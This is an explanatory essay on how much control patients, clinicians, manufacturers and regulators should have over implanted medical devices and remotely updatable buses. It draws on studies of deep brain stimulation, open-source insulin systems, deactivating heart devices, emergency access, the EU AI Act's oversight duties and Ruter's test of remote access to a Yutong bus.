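*Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful study of this question. They approached 59 consecutive Parkinson's patients approved for surgery at one US medical centre, and 52 took part. Before the operation and three and six months later, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives.

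Patients' control over life rose after surgery, but they wanted less control over the stimulator, although the researchers had expected both to rise. Among the 39 patients with complete interviews, the share giving reasons for wanting primary control fell from 48.7% before surgery to 30.8% at six months, while the share giving reasons for wanting none rose from 53.8% to 76.9%. Patients could give both kinds of reason, so the figures overlap. Many said they trusted the team, and some feared harming themselves or breaking the device.

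This finding supports only limited conclusions. The two changes were weakly related, with a correlation of −0.31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. All the stimulators were the continuous kind, and patients could only turn them on or off, so they were rating a kind of control they had never used. Several also changed how they understood the terms, describing the on/off switch as no control before surgery and as primary control by the end. The interviews took place between 2009 and about 2011, mostly with white men, and stopped at six months. Parkinson's gets worse over years, and patients whose symptoms return may want control back.

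An earlier study by Klein and colleagues had similar results. They ran a focus group with eight people and interviewed seven more, all of whom had stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most would not have been comfortable with sole or primary control and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. Asked about a future closed-loop device, some participants expected to express themselves better and others feared a distorted sense of self, according to *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019). Users might also feel less accountable for their own behaviour if other people held the device responsible for it.

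A sample of 15 can show what people worry about, but it is too small to estimate reliably how many share each worry. If 10 of the 15 had preferred clinician control, the true share among all such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, even if the sample had been random. Volunteers for experimental brain surgery aren't a random sample, and they may trust researchers more than most people do.

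For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 people working on such trials. Thirteen of them (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control, but not all of the 13 wanted patients to have more control. Several would give less control to patients whose electrodes stimulate the brain's reward circuit, because they might overuse it, and more to people with essential tremor. One wanted clinicians to need the patient's permission each time they gained access.

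Newer studies mostly record which mode patients chose. In Medtronic's pivotal trial, published as *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), 68 people enrolled and 45 reached the main evaluation, after which 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation. That is strong support from those who reached the evaluation, but about a third had left earlier, largely because of the screening criteria or for personal reasons, and everyone knew when they were on the adaptive mode. In Berlin, six of eight patients stayed on it. Neither result shows whether the patients would also have liked an arrow button.

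Other interviews suggest that patients use the same control very differently. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, all the patients had a remote control, but some avoided it and a few left it to their wives, while one carefully adjusted his stimulation around his medication. AMJ's *Parkinson’s Disease Surgery Restores Daily Independence* reports on ten people who felt independent again after stimulation but still feared that their symptoms would return.

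The clinic can enable the extra controls for each patient separately, so a designer doesn't need to know what the average patient wants. Merner and colleagues found that patients' answers before surgery about what they want don't predict their later answers well, so the clinic should ask again once the patient has lived with the device, and whenever it turns on the adaptive mode.

### Insulin systems that patients built themselves

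The best evidence for giving users more control comes from people who took it before manufacturers offered it. In 2013 many people with type 1 diabetes had a pump and a glucose sensor, but the two did not work together. Dana Lewis wanted a sensor alarm loud enough to wake her, so she and Scott Leibrand wrote software that predicted her glucose and recommended doses. Ben West had worked out how to communicate with a pump, and with his help the software was adjusting her insulin automatically by the end of the year. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS. The FDA did not approve the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, until September 2016.

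Other volunteers wrote Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS for Android phones. Users install the software themselves and can change almost everything, including the code. New AndroidAPS users must complete a series of learning objectives before the software will adjust insulin on its own, so they gain control as they show competence. Few commercial devices do anything similar.

The early systems depended on older Medtronic pumps that accepted radio commands from equipment the company had not supplied, which was also a security weakness. In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could change these pumps' settings and give a patient too much or too little insulin. It knew of nobody harmed this way. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update and offered replacements. Applying least privilege would have blocked the access that patients were using, and a manufacturer that blocks such access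 should give owners an authorised way to send the same commands.

A month earlier, the FDA had warned against unauthorised diabetes systems after one user received repeated insulin doses and needed treatment for an overdose. It had little direct power over the volunteers, who shared code and instructions rather than selling a finished product. The agency also offered a route to authorisation by creating categories for pumps, sensors and dosing algorithms that can work with one another, so that one company need not make all the parts. In January 2023 it cleared a version of Loop from Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, for people aged six and over. Patients had designed the original, but a named organisation was now responsible for faults and a doctor had to prescribe it.

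The CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Burnside, Lewis and colleagues published in 2022 as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, provided the evidence that the patients' algorithm worked. They randomly assigned 97 people, 48 of them children, to a system running the OpenAPS algorithm or to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. The outcome was time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. After 24 weeks, it had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or ketoacidosis (an emergency caused by too little insulin).

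When the comparison group moved to the open-source system for a further 24 weeks, it gained about as much as the first group had. Burnside and colleagues reported in 2023 that time in range across the whole period was about 12 percentage points higher with the system than without it. This makes it less likely that the original gain came from an unusual first six months.

CREATE has limits as evidence for user control. The research team supplied the system and supported the participants, so the trial tested the algorithm, not whether people can safely build and maintain their own systems. With 97 participants, it was too small to detect a rare, lethal error. Lewis, who started the project, was an author, although an author's hopes are less likely to bias glucose readings than symptom diaries. The comparison group used a pump without full automation. A 2019 trial of Tandem's commercial Control-IQ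 system found a gain of 11 points over a similar group, so CREATE shows that patients' software can perform comparably to a company's, but not that it is better.

Professional bodies have moved towards accepting these systems. In 2022 an international group of clinicians and researchers published a consensus statement in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* that supported open-source systems as a treatment option and gave doctors practical guidance. The American Diabetes Association says that professionals cannot prescribe unapproved systems but should help their users stay safe. This is the right way to treat patients who have taken more control than the rules foresaw, because a doctor who refuses to discuss the system will not hear about its faults.

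The case carries over only partly to other implants. A pump user sees the effect of a change, can disconnect the pump and inject insulin, and bears most of the risk of a mistake. Someone adjusting a brain stimulator has a usable fallback but poorer feedback. A defibrillator's owner gets no feedback until the heart goes wrong, so it would be a gamble for them to change when it shocks.

### Switching off a heart device

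A patient may also want a device to stop for good. A defibrillator can shock a dying person repeatedly, causing pain without prolonging life in a way they value. In 2010 the Heart Rhythm Society, the main US professional body for heart-rhythm specialists, led a consensus statement on such requests. It says that a patient with the capacity to decide may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, including a defibrillator or a pacemaker, whether or not they are terminally ill and even if they will die as a result. If the patient lacks capacity, a legally recognised representative can decide according to the patient's wishes.

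US law supports a patient's right to have an implant switched off, but only by analogy. In *Cruzan* (1990), a case about a feeding tube, the Supreme Court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), it accepted the distinction between refusing treatment, after which the patient dies of the disease, and assisted suicide. Neither case involved an implant. The European Heart Rhythm Association published a statement supporting a similar position in 2010, but national laws differ, particularly on pacemakers.

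The patient holds the authority here but has no Key, because stopping the device takes a clinic's programming device, a physician's order and someone who knows how to use the equipment, often a nurse or technician. In practice a manufacturer's representative may switch the device off, which the consensus statement recommends only under a clinician's supervision. A clinician who objects on grounds of conscience need not take part but must not abandon the patient, and should find a colleague who will do it.

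Objections to switching off heart implants centre on the pacemaker. Turning off a defibrillator removes protection against a future dangerous heart rhythm, and the patient may live for months. Turning off a pacemaker can bring death within minutes if the heart produces no rhythm of its own, and this can feel like killing to the person who does it. Kay and Bittner argued in 2009 for an ethical distinction between the two devices on such grounds. The physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy has examined a related worry, that an implant that has taken over a bodily function may count as part of the patient rather than as a treatment.

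The speed of death is a weak reason to treat switching off a pacemaker differently from switching off a ventilator, which can cause death just as quickly and which the law treats as withdrawing treatment. The pacemaker's location inside the body is not a much better reason, because other people maintain its battery and programme, and the patient could have refused it at the start. A stronger reason is that a pacemaker rarely causes suffering, so a request to stop it deserves careful questions about depression and about what the patient expects to happen. Those questions may lead to a delay, but they don't justify a veto.

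The more common failure is that nobody raises the question of deactivation. In 2004 Goldstein and colleagues reported interviews with relatives of 100 people who had died with a defibrillator. Only 27 remembered a clinician discussing deactivation, and eight said the patient had received a shock in the minutes before death. The interviews predate the consensus statement, so practice may have improved since.

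For a designer, this means building separate controls, so that staff can end the shocks while pacing continues. Whether to allow deactivation from a distance is harder. It would spare a dying patient a journey or the wait for a visit, but it would create a command that could kill someone else. A clinician at the bedside is slower and much safer, provided that the service sends one. (Staff who do not know the patient and have no programmer face a different problem, that of emergency access.)

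### When the device affects the judgement

A brain implant complicates this, because the patient decides about it with the organ it is treating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer's account of a Dutch case, first described by Leentjens and colleagues, in which stimulation left a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's in a lasting manic state that medication could not control. His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the device was on, but when it was off and he could consent, his illness severely disabled him.

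The doctors asked him while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live with the consequences in a psychiatric hospital. The procedure is defensible because he chose in the only state in which they judged him competent. But the state without stimulation is not neutral either, since a person who can barely move may accept almost anything to move again.

A 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, concludes that personality changes after stimulation are not the norm and are usually mild, temporary and manageable, often by adjusting the settings. But some patients resist that adjustment. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists an Australian study by Mosley and colleagues of ten people with psychiatric symptoms after stimulation, titled "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down".

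A closed-loop device for mood would add another difficulty. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues imagined an implant that looks for signs of hypomania (a mild form of mania) and misreads a patient who is having a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The implant cuts the stimulation and the patient becomes depressed. An override button would solve this, but a patient who really was becoming hypomanic would also feel wonderful and press it, so the press alone would not show whether the implant had made a mistake.

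Another interviewee suggested that the device should alert the patient before turning itself down and let the patient refuse. That seems right for a movement disorder. For a mood disorder, the refusal could expire after a limited time, perhaps a day, and the device could also notify a clinician or someone the patient has chosen. The device would then not disrupt the patient's weekend, and a mistake would not last for weeks. The patient would lose some privacy, because another person would learn that the implant had detected a possible change in mood.

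Patients can settle much of this in advance. Muñoz and colleagues recommend discussing early, as part of consent, when the clinician and the patient may each intervene, and suggest the patient could name a close caregiver to help. The agreement should state which signs would justify turning the stimulation down, to what level, and who can ask for it. The patient should be able to revise it whenever nobody doubts their capacity. Without an agreement, a spouse who notices reckless spending has no standing with the clinic, and a clinician who turns down the stimulation over the patient's protest can rely only on their own judgement.

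Raising and lowering the stimulation call for different rules. Where the electrodes reach the reward circuit, the clinic has good reason to cap how far a patient can raise it. Lowering it is less open to abuse, but symptoms can return quickly, and in depression they may include suicidal thoughts. A patient with capacity should still be able to end the treatment for good, as with a heart device. When the patient's capacity is in serious doubt, the clinic can return the device to the last settings at which the patient clearly had capacity and ask again. If the patient then repeats the request, the clinic should follow it.

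### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these controls. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

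- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as implants and closed-loop insulin systems do. The Act originally applied these duties to such products from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus" amendments, which the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026, move the date to 2 August 2028. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so many implants will stay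 outside Article 14 for as long as they remain in the body.

Some closed-loop devices may also fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Medtronic's thresholds look like such rules, while an algorithm that learned to predict glucose from patients' data would more clearly qualify as AI. Patients face the same loss of control with both, so a manufacturer would do well to apply the same list to both.

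Each device needs its own safe state. An insulin system can return to its preset pump rates, and adaptive brain stimulation can return to the constant strength that suited the patient before, but switching off is not a safe state for a pacemaker. The deaths linked to Boston Scientific's Safety Mode show that a fallback can itself be dangerous, so the manufacturer has to test it on patients who depend on the device.

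Article 14 also doesn't say that the overseer must be the patient. The Act requires organisations that use a system professionally to assign oversight to competent people, and it exempts people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A clinic can oversee an implant by reviewing its records every few months, which is far too slow to respond to a fall or a sleepless, manic week. A manufacturer could therefore comply with Article 14 by providing a stop function that only the clinic can operate, leaving the patient at home with no way to pause the algorithm.

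## Giving emergency medical staff access to an implant

A stop function that only the patient's own clinic can operate is no use in an emergency department in another city. Suppose a woman with an implanted defibrillator is in a car crash on holiday and needs an urgent operation. The staff have to switch off the defibrillator's shocks first, because it could fire during surgery. She is unconscious, and nobody there knows who made her implant. The surgical team cannot switch off the shocks if the implant accepts commands only from equipment that her cardiologist has authorised, but letting it accept commands from any equipment would also let strangers control it.

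Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, argued that locking out emergency staff can be at least as dangerous as leaving an implant unprotected. But a team that included some of the same researchers had shown in 2008 that a person near one model of defibrillator could change its settings, make it deliver a large shock or read private information. No attack on a patient's implant has been recorded, but people have used other technology to hurt patients. In 2007 and 2008, hackers caused seizures by putting animated images on epilepsy support websites.

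*A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) requires that any qualified responder be able to access the implant in an emergency, whether or not the patient knows them. The implant should authorize access without the patient's help or an internet connection, because people fall ill in places that don't have one. In *IMDfence*, Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020) added that a paramedic is unlikely to know the implant's make and model, so manufacturers would have to agree on a common standard. They concluded that no commercial implant offered true emergency access.

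### Who ends up holding the Key

Under open access at close range, the implant accepts any suitable equipment that is touching the patient or nearly so, which gives the Key to whoever is at the bedside. *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* (2019) states the assumption behind this, that patients would refuse physical contact with people they don't trust. An unconscious patient cannot refuse, and on a crowded train strangers stand very close without asking. Denning and colleagues did not think most security systems needed to guard against someone with prolonged physical control over a patient, since such a person has other ways to do harm. That is convincing for strangers, but less so for a relative or a member of staff who wants an attack to look like a device fault. The patient can also be harmed if the hospital has no equipment that fits the implant.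 Still, an intruder who needs to be at the bedside can only reach patients one at a time, which is a big advantage over a password that someone can steal and use widely.

Doctors already use magnets to control heart implants in an emergency. Holding a magnet over most implanted defibrillators suspends their shocks, and holding one over a pacemaker can make it pace at a fixed rate. The magnet works without a password or network and can't be used to reprogram the implant.

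But the response to a magnet varies between manufacturers. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, connected 15 defibrillators and eight pacemakers to a heart simulator and applied a magnet just after a session with the programmer. Defibrillators from Abbott, Boston Scientific, Medtronic and Microport immediately stopped treating fast rhythms. The Biotronik defibrillator did not respond until five to seven minutes after the session ended. This delay, which nobody had reported before, might affect a hospital team that had just read the implant, but it would not affect an ambulance crew without a programmer.

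The more common problem is probably that emergency staff have no magnet. Polish paramedics surveyed in *ICD‐Related Emergencies in Prehospital Care* often met patients with implanted defibrillators but rarely had a magnet available. In interviews for *Living with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and an implantable defibrillator*, people with an inherited heart-muscle disease described emergency staff who knew little about their devices. Some patients who had received unnecessary shocks carried their own magnet.

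People can also trigger an implant's magnet response by accident. *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets* cites a survey of 119 institutions covering 2,411 implants in the abdomen, where children often have them. Magnets had triggered a response in 31 cases, 11 of them at school. Accidental triggering is less likely in adults, who usually have the implant in the chest. Someone could trigger the response on purpose, but the effect is temporary and limited to one person.

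The patient can hold the Key on a token that they wear or carry. The simplest is a medical bracelet engraved with a password. If the bracelet comes off in the crash, the implant stays locked, and anyone who has read the password can get in until the clinic changes it. A password tattooed on the skin can't be lost this way, but an injury can make it unreadable, and it is even harder to change. *e-SAFE* (2018) uses the patient's phone, which a doctor could unlock with an unconscious patient's finger. It doesn't cover patients who are unconscious and whose phones are missing, which could easily be the case for the woman in the car crash.

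Another kind of token, a wristband, restricts access instead of granting it. While the patient wears it, the implant accepts only authorised equipment. Staff who need access take it off, and if it breaks or gets lost, the implant accepts other equipment too. This avoids the worst failure of the password bracelet, though staff have to know what the wristband is for. An intruder can also remove it, and a patient who forgets to charge it or chooses not to wear it has no protection.

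If hospitals hold an emergency credential, or can request one from a central service, the patient doesn't have to carry anything. This is often called "break-glass" access, after the fire alarm. It fails when the network is down, when staff cannot identify the patient, or when nobody remembers a procedure they last used two years ago. Its security failure is also worse than that of any token, because a credential that works on every patient's implant would have to be available in thousands of hospitals for as long as the implants last, and one leak would expose everyone. Temporary passwords for single patients would reduce that danger but make the hospital more dependent on the service that issues them. That service might be the manufacturer, and manufacturers' systems can be unavailable too, as Boston Scientific's network disruption in August 2026 showed.

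Some proposals give staff access immediately and review it afterward. The device or its programmer records each emergency entry, and someone checks the record later. The review can catch an employee who abuses access. It would have helped the hospital that suspected a physician of tampering but found no evidence left. It does little against a stranger who gives no name. It could also hurt a patient if a doctor hesitates for fear of blame or fills in a form before acting. Recording should therefore start automatically, and staff can explain the entry once the patient is stable.

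Finally, the implant could use the heart rhythm, the patient's posture and perhaps the location to judge whether there is an emergency, and open if it detects one. This proposal comes closest to giving an AI system the Key. If the implant missed an emergency, it would lock the doctors out. If it detected one wrongly, it would open to anyone nearby, including an attacker who has found a way to fake an emergency. Better AI would reduce both errors, but the implant would still have no way of detecting that a surgeon plans to operate. That plan is the reason for switching off the defibrillator of the woman in the car crash, whose heart rhythm may be normal.

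### What patients and professionals preferred

Denning and colleagues presented most of these options to patients at a Boston hospital. They interviewed 13 people aged 41 to 80, nine with pacemakers and four with defibrillators. Each saw eight mock-ups, and 11 of the patients gave usable ratings. Four years later, Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, presented six options to 24 professionals at three US workshops.

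| Option | Patients who liked / disliked it (of 11) | Professionals who liked / disliked it (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband with emergency alerts | 5 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| Close-range equipment | 3 / 0 | 9 / 6 |
| Implant that detects an emergency | 3 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| Central database of temporary passwords | not shown | 9 / 5 |
| Password on a medical bracelet | 0 / 3 | 7 / 11 |
| Password in a tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | 2 / 3 | 4 / 13 |

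The patients' favourite wristband protected the implant, sounded an alarm near strong magnets, and called an ambulance if it detected a cardiac emergency. No patient liked a plain wristband with the same security, and four disliked it. Patients apparently wanted the medical help and tolerated the security.

The patients often objected to how a system would affect their daily lives. One said the bracelet would make her feel like an invalid, and another asked why he should have to show people that something was wrong with him. Six of the 11 disliked an ordinary visible tattoo, and a Jewish patient associated it with concentration camps. Several objected to an implant that would open itself to access without telling them, and some noticed that it had no manual override. Patients also worried that hospitals might not have the right equipment. No patient disliked close-range equipment, and some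 liked that a conscious patient gives a kind of consent by allowing the contact.

Ten of 12 respondents said they were not concerned that somebody might change their implant's settings without permission, and seven of ten were not concerned that medical staff would be unable to change them in an emergency. Yet seven of nine agreed that future implants should have some protection.

The researchers suggested offering three systems together so that more patients would have one they liked: close-range equipment, the wristband with alerts and the ultraviolet tattoo. Nine of the 11 liked at least one of these. But the researchers noted that emergency staff would have to work out which system a patient had and find the equipment for it, and every hospital would need to buy all the equipment and train people to use it. A single system that everybody recognises would be safer for an unconscious patient.

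The workshop results on the tattoo were similar, with half of the professionals saying they would have recommended against it. They praised the wristband mainly because taking it off always gives access. Their complaints were that it doesn't protect patients who aren't wearing it, that it might call ambulances needlessly and that crews would need training. They liked the implant that detects emergencies less than patients did. One participant wrote that "current devices can't even recognize some arrhythmias correctly". They asked who would run the database, who would pay for it and how to look up an unidentified patient. Some had doubts about close-range equipment because it would be expensive, might differ between manufacturers and would have to be available in every hospital.

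They generally advised that staff must always be able to access the implant, in few steps, without depending on a central system or a conscious, cooperative patient. One participant asked the designers to "please, please, please keep it SIMPLE". Participants also pointed out that unplanned access happens outside emergencies too, because patients move house, travel and change cardiologists, and their records do not always follow them.

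The two studies together cover 37 people, too few to estimate what patients or hospital staff in general want. The workshops included nurses, cardiologists, a manufacturer's representative and a venture capitalist, but only one emergency physician and one anaesthetist. The published list of roles accounts for 19 of the 24 participants and includes no paramedics. Nobody had to use any of the systems under time pressure. Both studies also predate Abbott's 2017 recall, which may have changed how patients think about tampering.

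Even so, the reasons people gave are more useful than the ratings, and they count against the wristband, which came first in both studies. Patients would have to wear and charge it every day for years. Close-range access is the better default because it protects patients without requiring them to do anything. Patients who want the alerts could still add a wristband.

### How long staff wait

No published study appears to have measured how often an implant's access controls delay emergency staff, perhaps because strict controls have been rare. Denning and colleagues wrote in 2014 that implants of the time did not control access device by device, so the delays that hospitals know about come mostly from missing magnets, programmers and knowledge.

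*Performance of a remote interrogation system for the in-hospital evaluation* provides the nearest measurement. It studied a service that lets hospital staff without a programmer read a Boston Scientific implant and send the data to the company for review. In 130 of the first 254 transmissions, the clinician stayed on the line and got the results almost immediately. In the other 124, the clinician asked for a call back, which took 13.9 minutes on average and 44 minutes at the longest. The longest review was for a patient whose defibrillator had delivered 16 shocks during nine episodes and had no treatment left to give.

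A quarter of an hour is acceptable for finding out why someone fainted yesterday, but far too long when a defibrillator is shocking a patient without cause. The service could only read implants, so these times do not measure how long it would take to get permission to change one. But they came from a company with staff ready to answer, and a central service that also had to verify the caller's identity would probably be slower.

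### Opening only what the emergency requires

Emergency staff rarely need full access to an implant, so it need not be either fully locked or fully open. *Balancing Security and Safety* (James, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a review presented at a European cyber security conference, describes emergency access as a set of limited routes into the device. One route might only let staff read data, another might let them suspend treatment, and a third might let them change a few settings. These limits apply the principle of least privilege by giving staff only the access they need.

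Emergency access to a heart implant could sensibly be given in stages. Anyone at the bedside should be able to suspend the shocks with a physical action, as they can now with a magnet, because delay is dangerous and the action is temporary. Reading the make, model and current settings could require equipment in close contact with the patient. Permanent reprogramming can usually wait for the correct programming device and an identified clinician, so an intruder who managed to suspend the shocks would still be unable to reprogram the implant. Emergency access should not extend to the firmware, because emergency treatment does not require a software update.

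An AI implant needs an equivalent of the magnet, and its effect should be predictable to someone unfamiliar with the device. For adaptive brain stimulation, it could return the device to the constant strength that the clinic has already tested. James and colleagues cite a 2022 case report of a patient who came to an emergency department with a malfunctioning brain stimulator. An emergency doctor who cannot judge whether an unfamiliar algorithm is working properly can still judge whether the patient improves once the stimulation is steady. An implant whose fixed mode is dangerous to some patients would need a different emergency action.

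### What the FDA and the 2026 review ask for

The FDA's February 2026 guidance does not specifically address emergency access or ask manufacturers to provide it. It advises that devices should deny whatever they do not expressly permit, but a manufacturer could still design and permit an emergency route. The guidance also suggests a physical switch for risky commands, as an extra safeguard on top of the electronic check. Emergency access would instead use the same kind of switch to let in somebody who has no credential.

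Three of the FDA's more general recommendations could still help. It wants manufacturers to ensure that a control against one kind of risk, such as hacking, does not create a new risk to patient safety. It asks them to consider how a device should respond when authentication fails. It also recommends that devices record events such as login attempts and store the records outside the device. A careful manufacturer could use these recommendations to design emergency access, but a more cautious one could satisfy them with a locked implant and a telephone number, and would be less likely to be blamed for a break-in.

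James and colleagues think that silence from regulators encourages this kind of caution. They argue that each proposal only moves the risk: close-range access puts it on patients, emergency credentials make clinicians liable, and an implant that judges the situation hides it in an algorithm. In their view the decision about who should bear it belongs in public rules. They want regulators to do the following:

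- set a maximum time for gaining emergency access, and require predictable behaviour when networks or equipment fail;
- make manufacturers keep emergency access working and secure for the whole life of the implant;
- require a record of every emergency override, including failed attempts, that names who is accountable;
- align the rules across countries;
- make sure, before certification or purchase, that people can carry out the procedure under stress.

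The argument for these measures is stronger than the evidence for them. The paper reviews work published from 2008 to 2025, and the team did not question patients or staff or run timed tests. They acknowledge that few studies have looked at how people handle implants in emergencies, and they borrow conclusions from other kinds of digital health care. They do not cover AI. Their central claim is that beyond some point, stronger security always slows emergency access. They present this as a testable hypothesis, and the wristband may be an exception, because it adds protection in daily life and comes off in seconds.

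The time limit and the record of failed attempts are the two of their proposals that would most help a patient like the woman in the car crash. A limit would give manufacturers a figure to design for, but it should apply to staff who have never seen the implant and are using equipment an ordinary hospital owns. The record would provide the count that nobody has published. It would miss emergencies in which staff had no equipment to try with, so hospitals and ambulance services would have to report those separately.

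## Limiting who can stop vehicles and power equipment from a distance

An intruder who has to be at the bedside can interfere with only one implant at a time, but a stop command sent over the mobile network could reach every bus in a fleet or thousands of solar plants. An attacker could send one, or a manufacturer could, by mistake or on its government's orders. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested whether a bus maker had the access to send such a command.

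### What the bus test found

Ruter took two electric buses into a disused mine west of Oslo to cut them off from outside signals (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong had direct access to its bus for updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

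The test also showed that nobody could watch passengers through the cameras, which had no internet connection, or drive the bus remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report. Experts did find weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. The safety of a manufacturer's Key therefore depends on its suppliers too.

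The test compared only two buses, one new and one three years old, so the difference may have more to do with age than with country of origin. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also takes over-the-air updates. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings considered this a problem for all vehicles with such electronics.

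### "Kill switch" headlines and Yutong's denial

Some later accounts dropped the words "in theory". Chapman's GB News article *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* (2026) described a built-in switch that could turn buses off without warning. Ruter had found a maintenance link that somebody could misuse, not a component built to stop buses. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, stated that Yutong could disable the buses "at will".

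People drive the buses that Ruter examined, and the remote access runs through conventional software. The OECD, which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, still classed the story as an "AI Hazard" in *European Governments Investigate Remote Control Risks in Chinese AI-Enabled Electric Buses* (2025), reasoning that the buses operate at least partly autonomously. Ruter's finding matters for AI because the same kind of link could deliver a new driving model.

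Yutong told a German newspaper that controlling or deactivating the buses from China was technically impossible. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company said this was because the unit that handles the mobile connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking, and because updates require the operator's explicit approval and change only comfort functions, screens and diagnostic software. Ruter then clarified that it had identified a theoretical risk and knew of no incidents.

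Yutong and Ruter agree that nobody can steer the bus from a distance, but they disagree about the power supply. A bus that loses power stops even if nobody can reach its brakes, so Yutong's point about steering and braking doesn't settle the disagreement. Its point about approval concerns company procedures, which Yutong could change while the link stays in place. Ruter does not appear to have published a demonstration in which someone stopped a bus this way. An independent laboratory could test this in the same mine with Yutong's engineers present, which would give other cities more information than further statements from Yutong and Ruter.

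British ministers took months to reach a public position. On 8 January 2026 Lord Harper, a former transport secretary, asked the government to confirm that officials had already found a flaw. The minister replied that his department was still looking into it, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. RSIS dates the end of the British inquiry to 3 January, which conflicts with that answer. In May the Transport Secretary told a parliamentary committee that the risk was under control (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026).

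### Ruter's firewall and delay

Ruter's remedy takes advantage of how simple the bus is. Its systems are only loosely integrated, and a single route connects its critical functions with the outside world. Ruter described three measures:

1. A firewall on that route keeps control local and blocks intruders.
2. A delay holds back incoming signals, so that Ruter can examine an update before it reaches the bus.
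3. If necessary, Ruter can isolate the bus from outside contact altogether.

This lets the operator refuse updates without Yutong's cooperation. Yutong still writes the software, but it can no longer change a bus without Ruter noticing. The drawback is delay, since an urgent security patch waits in the same queue as a suspicious update.

Ruter may learn less from the delay than it hoped. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property. (Tjomsland works at the University of South-Eastern Norway, whose advisers presented the test's findings.) An operator that holds an encrypted file knows that an update has arrived but not what is in it. It could install the update on one bus and watch for a week, which would catch an obvious fault, such as Tesla's late camera image, but not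 a command written to take effect next year. To find such a command, the operator or a laboratory it trusts would need a readable copy of the software, which the purchase contract would have to guarantee.

Others have suggested unplugging the SIM card. Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says this isolates the bus without affecting how it drives, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). Breivik and Tjomsland reply that nobody demonstrated this in Ruter's test, which only raised the possibility of disconnecting the whole communication module. Researchers were due to test it in autumn 2026. Signals can also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a manufacturer could build an electronic SIM into a chip unnoticed. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's single route, unless the other connections don't reach the critical systems.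 The autumn tests should show whether they do.

Ruter's experts compare the functions of today's buses with those of a 2016 car, and they expect the risk to grow as makers add driver assistance and autonomy. Firewalls will also become harder to use, because it is harder to separate a driving system from the data it needs than to separate an entertainment screen from a battery controller.

### Updating at the depot

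Some operators have avoided the problem by not using the wireless link for updates. Pelican says its own staff update British Yutong buses in person, with the operator's written permission. The Transport Secretary wrote in the letter that England's 600 or so Yutong buses are updated in workshops and that the government's vehicle approval agency was satisfied with the procedure.

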